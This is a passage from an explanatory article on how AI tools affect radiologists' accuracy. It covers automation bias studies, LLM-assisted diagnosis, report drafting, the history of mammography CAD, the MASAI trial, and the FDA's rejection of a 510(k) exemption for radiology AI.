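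### What happens when the AI is wrong

In Collab-CXR, the size of the AI's error predicted its effect on radiologists' accuracy better than any characteristic of the radiologists did. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's average, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points. Errors that large were rare, with only 371 assessments in that group, but each raised radiologists' error by about as much as 25 good predictions lowered it. Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

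Other researchers have studied this directly by choosing cases where the AI is wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial software. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless vessel as an aneurysm during routine use. The radiologists did not know how the scans had been chosen, and beforehand they had seen five examples in which the software was right.

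Three of the readers were trainees with a year or less of brain imaging experience. They were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the false alarms without the software, but in only 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the software and 9 times without it. The three board-certified general radiologists changed much less, and the three neuroradiologists were equally certain with and without the software.

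The trainees also benefited the most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, which corresponds to 11 more correct detections of an aneurysm, but they also made 12 more unnecessary recommendations for MRI. In ordinary use there would be many more false alarms for every aneurysm found, because only about 2% of people have one and the researchers chose a much higher proportion of scans with aneurysms.

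Some of the extra follow-up may come from legal caution rather than misplaced trust in the software. Two readers said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, in which case the patient could still have an extra scan.

Experience offered less protection in mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists suggestions from a purported AI about how suspicious each mammogram was. According to Inside Precision Medicine, inexperienced readers chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% when it was wrong. For readers averaging more than 15 years of experience, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. Each drop combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so it overstates the harm if right suggestions helped.

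Those suggestions could be too high or too low, but a model that misses a cancer may be especially dangerous because it gives the radiologist nothing to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The aneurysm study could not detect this harm because its researchers selected scans on which the AI had raised false alarms, not scans on which it had missed aneurysms.

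### Language models with persuasive reasons

A language model can suggest a diagnosis and give reasons for it. In an August 2026 study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, 10 readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with help from a strong or a weak system. The strong system was GPT-5 working from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, and 76% of its diagnoses were correct. The weak system was GPT-4o working from the images themselves, and it was correct in 27% of cases.

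The article attributes the higher accuracy to the expert descriptions, but the model changed too, so the study can't show how much each contributed. A radiologist had also already done the hardest part of the task for the strong system by finding and describing the abnormality, so the system's 76% doesn't measure how well GPT-5 reads scans.

In the study, better-argued suggestions made readers less likely to reject correct advice but more likely to accept wrong advice, with odds 1.71 times as high. For example, if readers would otherwise accept 25% of wrong suggestions, they would accept 36% when the suggestions were better argued. For one patient with a solitary fibrous tumour, the model suggested a different tumour, synovial sarcoma, with a persuasive argument, and four of five readers accepted it. In another case, three of five readers had the wrong diagnosis until the model correctly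 identified a fungal infection, and then all five had the right one. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

Another limitation is that a model working from the radiologist's description can't find a tumour she missed, although it can suggest a diagnosis she hadn't considered. In an experiment reported by AuntMinnie, 12 readers described 40 brain MRI scans and listed their diagnoses, then revised the list after GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses based on their descriptions. The model was more accurate when the descriptions were better.

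### Editing a draft report

A radiologist who is given a draft report has to check many statements at once, and the time she saves depends partly on how many she accepts without changes. Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, instead tested a tool that suggests the next words as the radiologist types. Suggestions appear in grey, and she can accept them with the Tab key or keep typing. Three radiologists each wrote reports on 50 chest X-rays with and without the tool.

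| Radiologist | Suggestions accepted | Change in writing time |
|---|---|---|
| Board-certified, 8 years of experience | 68% | 27% less |
| Resident, 4 years | 66% | 11% less |
| Resident, 3 years | 41% | 9% more |
| All three | 59% | 8% less |

Only the first radiologist's time saving was statistically significant, and the average saving is far below the 49% that Harrison.ai reports from its pilot study of full drafts. The radiologist who became slower still rated the tool 4 out of 5 for improving writing speed, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the slowdown.

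Pellegrini and colleagues also report an 18% time saving on complex reports, but this may be partly or entirely an artefact of regression to the mean. They classified reports as complex if they had taken a long time to write without AI, and a report that took unusually long by chance will probably take less time on the second attempt with any tool. The same effect would make the quick reports slower, and those did take 13% longer with AI, although that difference was not significant.

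The study provides little evidence about errors. Pellegrini and colleagues compared the finished reports with the hospital's originals using automatic metrics, which showed no sign of a serious decline. But these metrics can miss a finding reported on the wrong side or an omitted pneumothorax, and nobody checked the reports against the images. To find out how many AI errors remain after editing, researchers would have to put known errors into drafts and count those still there when the radiologist signs. They would also need reports written without AI for comparison, because radiologists make mistakes too.

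### Remedies and how well they work

Dratsch told RSNA (2023) that the mammography team wanted to find ways to present AI output that keep radiologists critical of it. Researchers have since tested several, with modest results.

If a radiologist commits to an answer before she sees the AI's, the AI can't stop her from searching the image. In the aneurysm study, readers looked at the AI's marks first, which may have increased the bias. But a radiologist who reads first still has to work out how to combine her opinion with the AI's. One group of 35 in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment always read without AI first, and their data contributed to the finding that AI harms confident readers. The experiment wasn't designed to compare the two orders, so reading first may still reduce some errors.

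In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed doctors four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of the AI's diagnosis, so that they could compare the patient's X-ray with the examples and reject a diagnosis that didn't fit. Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays. The AI diagnosed two-thirds of these correctly.

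| Help shown | Doctors' accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, doctors did slightly better with the examples, but each figure is uncertain by more than 10 percentage points in either direction. When the AI was wrong, adding examples to the diagnosis made no difference, so there is no sign that they helped doctors catch errors. Wrong advice did not visibly reduce doctors' accuracy in this study, perhaps because the films the AI got wrong were so hard that accuracy was already low without it.

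The form of a written explanation may matter more. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which step-by-step reasoning gave the best diagnostic results. A list of possible diagnoses, the format doctors know best, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step reasoning may give doctors something to check at each stage, while a list mainly gives them plausible alternatives. But Song's results suggest that any well-written argument can persuade even when it is wrong.

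In Song's study, readers and the model worked together more successfully when the model was confident, but this association doesn't show that displaying confidence helps. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's confidence directly, as a probability for every finding, and uncertain predictions still made the radiologists' readings worse.

A hospital could instead hide predictions in the middle of the range. Based on Agarwal and colleagues' figures, this should remove much of the harm and keep the benefit of confident negative predictions. But radiologists would soon learn that a missing prediction means the AI was uncertain, and they might treat those films differently. Finding out would require an experiment with the new display.

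No one has found a reliable way to predict which radiologists will benefit from the software, so Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with and without it on cases like those they will see at work. The test would need many cases, because the differences between radiologists are small compared with the chance variation from case to case.

### Why some studies find a benefit and others don't

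Several multi-reader studies found clear gains, including the prostate MRI experiment with 61 readers and the tomosynthesis study with 18. Agarwal and colleagues tested under different conditions, so their results do not contradict these findings.

One likely reason is the type of help the software gives. Software that marks a possible breast cancer shows the radiologist where to look, and she can then judge the spot herself. A 40% probability of airspace opacity gives her nothing new to inspect. Marks should help most with small abnormalities that are easy to recognise once pointed out, and probabilities should help least when the reader has already seen a patch and is unsure what to call it.

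Readers with less training often have more to gain, as the aneurysm study found. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* mainly reports a benefit for the non-radiologists in an experiment with 223 physicians, about half of them radiologists. Experience predicted little in Collab-CXR, perhaps because all the participants were practising radiologists. A meta-analysis of fracture studies, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, found that the type of scan and the seniority of the readers together explained about half of the variation in accuracy with AI. Junior doctors were less accurate than senior ones even with AI, so a large gain doesn't necessarily bring them to the same level.

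Some negative results come from studies that are too small. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a 2023 study, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.3% over 240 readings. The rise was not significant, but a study of that size would usually miss a real gain of three percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues' result is harder to attribute to a small sample because they used nearly 42,000 assessments.

A study's result also depends on how often the AI is wrong. By Yu and colleagues' figures, the harm would cancel the benefit if 4% of the AI's predictions were off by more than 80 points and the rest were nearly right. A study that selects cases where the AI fails will therefore find automation bias, and one with an accurate AI and few failures will find a gain, even if the radiologists behave identically in both. Readers can allow for this only if the researchers report the radiologists' accuracy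 separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong.

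## Do the results of reader studies hold in the clinic?

Researchers choose the cases in a reader study, including how many of the patients are ill, whereas a hospital has to take whoever comes. In a breast screening programme, nearly all the women are healthy. Radiologists also work under different conditions in a study, so software that helps them there may help more or less in a clinic.

Radiologists in reader studies, like those in the comparisons with AI models, know that no patient depends on their answers, and they often lack the earlier scans and clinical notes they would have in a hospital. These conditions can make unaided radiologists look worse than they are, which leaves the software more room to improve their results. Studies can also understate the software's benefit, because a radiologist rushed by hospital work may miss more than she did in the study, so a second opinion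 could help her more. But she also has less time to check it.

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review that found signs of such a gap. In reader studies of mammograms, AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87, against 0.81 for radiologists. But AI performed similarly to radiologists when compared with their original readings in screening programmes. The artificial conditions of reader studies may explain part of the radiologists' disadvantage in them, although the two kinds of study also used different cases.

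### When disease is rare

Suppose a program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The table shows its results on 10,000 mammograms from a test set in which half the women have cancer, and on 10,000 from a screening programme in which 0.6% do.

| | Test set, 50% with cancer | Screening, 0.6% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 5,000 | 60 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 54 |
| Women without cancer | 5,000 | 9,940 |
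| False alarms | 500 | 994 |
| **Share of alarms that are correct** | **90%** | **5%** |

The program is equally accurate in both columns, but when a radiologist uses it for screening, about 18 of every 19 alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be correct, the program would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

The higher share of false alarms in the clinic also changes how radiologists respond to the program. After 18 false alarms, a radiologist has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and she may dismiss the one that marks a cancer. She would not learn to do this from a test set in which nine out of ten alarms are right.

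### Computer-aided detection in mammography

In June 1998, the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) program for mammography, the ImageChecker M1000 from R2 Technology. According to *Expanding Horizons*, a laser scanner digitized each film, and the program looked for clusters of at least three bright spots, which could be calcium deposits, and for larger masses with lines radiating from the centre. Its developers had trained it on only several hundred cases. Radiologists had to read the films themselves before looking at the program's marks.

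Expectations for computer-aided detection (CAD) were high. According to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, an FDA medical officer told the agency's advisers that the program could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists then identified. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, point out that the early supporting studies took place in laboratories and measured whether CAD could mark cancers on selected mammograms. Those studies couldn't show whether radiologists would act on the marks.

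An early study in clinical practice, by Freer and Ulissey, was also encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that radiologists found 19.5% more cancers with CAD, while the share of women recalled for more tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. But the gain was only 8 cancers on top of 41, and radiologists rejected 97.4% of the program's marks.

US radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients.

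The first large study of CAD in clinical use, published by Fenton and colleagues in 2007, examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician. Contemporary OB/GYN reports that biopsies increased by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate did not change.

Supporters of CAD disputed this. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes research by Gromet's group in which CAD helped single readers find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. The European randomised trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers without it. Fenton's data came from the first years of CAD, when radiologists were still learning to use it.

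Lehman and colleagues tried to answer this question with 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 US radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, using CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. Among the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% against 89.6%), perhaps because they overlooked cancers that the program had not marked. This is weak evidence of harm, because the comparison covers only a subgroup and the mammograms were not randomly assigned to CAD. The study as a whole is much better evidence that CAD brought no large benefit.

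Lehman and colleagues attribute the difference between reader studies and the clinic to the rarity of cancer. On the most optimistic view, CAD helps radiologists find 20% more cancers, or about one more per 1,000 women. CAD would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms, and the radiologist would have to dismiss them all while acting on the one that marked the extra cancer. If half of the 1,000 women had cancer, as in some test sets, a 20% gain could mean finding 480 cancers instead of 400, with only 25 to 50 false marks for each extra cancer.

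CAD spread despite these results. By 2016, over 92% of US facilities with digital mammography had it, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*. In a commentary that MDedge adapted, Fenton called on Congress to end Medicare payment for CAD and argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technology until large studies prove it works in practice.

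### The MASAI trial

Current programs learn from far more images than ImageChecker did, so the failure of CAD doesn't show that they will fail too. The best test so far is the Swedish trial MASAI, which enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and was funded by public bodies and a cancer charity. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload.

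In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The trial randomly assigned half of the women to this double reading. For the other half, Transpara, a later version of the program in the tomosynthesis study, first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. If it was 8 or higher, they could also display marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the images themselves. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

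The last three rows of the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
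| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), with only seven more false positives. The reduction in reading time may differ from 44%, because some mammograms take longer to read than others.

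The trial's main outcome, the interval cancer rate, was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial showed non-inferiority, because the whole interval was below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. It did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, although AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) presents the result as a reduction.

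The higher sensitivity with AI may partly reflect overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Adding the cancers found at screening gives 420 known cancers with AI and 355 without it, although randomisation should have made these totals nearly equal. Some of the difference of 65 may be due to chance. The rest would be cancers that AI-supported screening found early and that would otherwise have appeared more than two years later, or never. Finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity just as much as finding a dangerous one.

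The cancers found give reasons for both optimism and caution. AI-supported screening found 53 more invasive cancers, including 10 more of the aggressive triple-negative type, but did not find more low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. However, 33 of the 53 were the lowest grade, and the number of cancers larger than 2 cm hardly differed between the groups (44 and 48). If earlier detection is helping, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers in later screening rounds.

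### A test of a workflow

MASAI compared two screening procedures, so it did not measure how much using AI improves a radiologist's accuracy. Mammograms in the AI group had fewer readers, and those readers knew the risk score, saw the software's marks and had special instructions for the highest scores. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result. The AI group's results also include 342 women whose mammograms the software failed to process, since such failures would also happen in ordinary use.

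The workflow deliberately uses the effect of prevalence on readers. Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to know when cancer was unlikely, so that they would raise fewer false alarms, and when it was likely, so that they would search harder. The radiologists still used their own judgment. They were told to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive, yet they recalled only 39% of these women.

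The gain in cancer detection was about 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better and come to trust it more, although chance could also explain the change. A reader study that lasts a few weeks would miss any such learning.

Other ways of adding AI have produced different gains. In two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, cancer detection increased by only 4% to 5%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports larger increases in routine programmes, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in Germany and from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark. These programmes were not randomised trials, so differences between the women or the radiologists may have contributed to the increases.

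Simulating a new workflow on old scans leaves out how radiologists would respond to it. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations that simulated using AI to decide which scans needed a radiologist. This could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. These estimates use readings by radiologists who did not know the AI's choice, and the MASAI trial was designed on the assumption that knowing it changes how they read.

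MASAI's results may also not apply in countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is common in the United States, because there is no second reading to eliminate. Swedish radiologists recalled about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. The trial used one AI program and one make of mammography machine.

### Finding more aneurysms

Software for other diseases has less evidence behind it. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes September 2026 research at Northwell Health, a US hospital group, on a program from the company Aidoc that looks for brain aneurysms. The study covered 3,856 CT scans of blood vessels that radiologists had read in their normal work. The program found 55 patients with aneurysms that the radiologists had not reported, which would have increased detection by 39%.

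The radiologists did not see the program's output, so the study measured only the program's potential benefit. The published percentages imply that 195 scans showed an aneurysm. Radiologists reported 140 of these, and the program flagged 165, including the 55 that radiologists missed. It also raised about 46 false alarms. Radiologists would have had to accept all 55 additional correct alerts to get the full benefit, and reject every false alarm to avoid unnecessary follow-up.

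According to the same figures, the radiologist and the program never missed the same aneurysm, which is unlikely in almost 4,000 scans. Presumably the researchers checked only the scans on which the radiologist or the program had reported something. If so, the sensitivities of 71.8% for radiologists and 84.6% for the program are both too high.

### What radiologists think of a brain-bleed tool

In the aneurysm study, the program could help only when it disagreed with the radiologist. A June 2026 survey suggests that radiologists rarely trust AI when it disagrees with them. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) asked 65 radiologists in a US teleradiology network about an FDA-cleared program that marks possible brain bleeds on CT. The researchers had no outside funding and reported no conflicts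 of interest.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 51% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3% |
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18% |
| The time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 34% |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 11% |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35% |
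| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32% |
| I check a scan less thoroughly if the AI calls it negative | 6% |

Del Gaizo and colleagues connect the complaints about false alarms to an "accuracy paradox", in which an accurate program seems inaccurate to users because most of its alerts are wrong when the disease is rare. Some radiologists also said the output arrived after they had dictated the report. A reader study would not reveal this delay if the researchers prepared all the output beforehand.

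The survey measures opinions, and people may not notice or admit that they check some scans less carefully. A radiologist who says she doesn't trust a conflicting alert may still look again and find a bleed she had missed. The answers also come from one network using one program, so they are weak evidence of how well other tools work.

### Peer review of reports written with AI drafts

On 30 November 2026, Aidoc announced a study that comes closer to measuring how AI affects finished work. Aidoc's First Read, which does not yet have FDA clearance, drafts reports for CT scans and chest X-rays. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which radiologists had used the drafts. They looked for disagreements likely to matter clinically.

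| | With First Read | Without it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 2.4% | 4.4% | 45% |
| Chest X-ray | 3.3% | 4.8% | 31% |

This amounts to 20 fewer important disagreements per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-ray reports. With so many cases, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The study is also more relevant to patients than one that grades the AI's drafts, because the reviewers judged radiologists' finished reports.

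But Aidoc makes the product and released the results itself, calling them preliminary. The comparison is fair only if the two groups of cases were similar, and random assignment is the best way to achieve that. If radiologists chose when to use First Read, they may have used it more often on simple scans. Suppose the AI has no effect on errors, and reviewers find an important error in 1% of reports on simple scans and 11% of reports on difficult ones. If 14% of the scans read with AI and 34% of the others were difficult, the error rates would be 2.4% and 4.4%, the same as in the CT results.

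A similar bias would arise if more careful radiologists were the first to adopt the product. Hiding from the reviewers whether AI was used doesn't prevent either problem, because it only keeps their opinion of AI from affecting their grades. The reviewers can also miss an abnormality that the original radiologist missed.

### The dispute over testing before release

If studies before release predict clinical benefit poorly, regulators could rely more on monitoring products once hospitals use them. Harrison.ai, which makes one of the report-drafting tools, proposed a version of this in October 2025. Companies that want to sell imaging software in the United States usually have to show the FDA that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, through a procedure called a 510(k). Harrison.ai petitioned for a partial exemption from this requirement for software that detects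 abnormalities, helps diagnose them or moves urgent scans up the worklist.

Under the main conditions listed in the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025), a company would have needed at least one earlier clearance for a related type of product, and would have had to monitor performance after release and provide training. Companies would still have had to meet the existing testing requirements, but the FDA would no longer have reviewed the results before the products went on sale.

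According to the petition, radiologists readily detect changes that make such software less safe or effective, either by looking at the images or through routine testing. This claim was important because the FDA considers whether users would notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone when it decides on an exemption. The petition's other main assumption was that a company with one cleared product knows how to develop and test the next one.

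On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused a 510(k) exemption for radiology AI, for reasons Carey summarises in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency said that the true diagnosis may be unknown when the software misleads a radiologist. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Experiments on automation bias support this point, since radiologists often failed to tell good AI advice from bad.

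A radiologist would find it even harder to notice that a program had become less accurate. Suppose she reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 30 of which show cancer. If the program's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would flag 24 cancers instead of 27. She would have to notice three missing alerts in a year, and she would not know about any cancers she had also missed.

The FDA also rejected the argument from experience. Over several years, it had put every submission for one type of detection or diagnosis software on hold, partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of these submissions came from companies that already had a similar product on the market. The agency added that software that finds abnormalities requires different test methods from software that judges abnormalities the user has already found. It also objected that the petition gave it no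 way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan.

Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The RSNA (2026) agreed that the current rules, written when devices rarely changed, suit software badly, and that a program that can't be updated may become less accurate as patients and scanners change. But it opposed the exemption, arguing that AI can miss a disease without any sign of error, that a program that works in one hospital may do worse in another, and that monitoring after release is still too weak to replace review.

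The American College of Radiology (2026) proposed many changes in case the FDA granted the petition, but did not ask the agency to reject it outright. One change would require companies and hospitals to take part in an independent national registry that compares how products perform at different sites. Pooling results would make a decline like the one in the example much easier to detect. The College runs such a registry, so it has relevant experience but also an interest in this proposal.

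It also suggested that if only doctors qualified to read scans could use the software, studies of whether AI improves readers might matter less and the FDA could rely on the software's standalone accuracy instead. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues counts against this, because an accurate AI did not help professional radiologists on average.

The FDA recommended a narrower option, the predetermined change control plan, in which a company gets advance approval for specified future changes to a cleared product. The RSNA wants these plans to be compulsory and wants both hospitals and companies to report problems directly to the FDA. More monitoring would also need funding, but the College notes that insurers don't pay specifically for checking how AI performs at a particular site, and many small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances.
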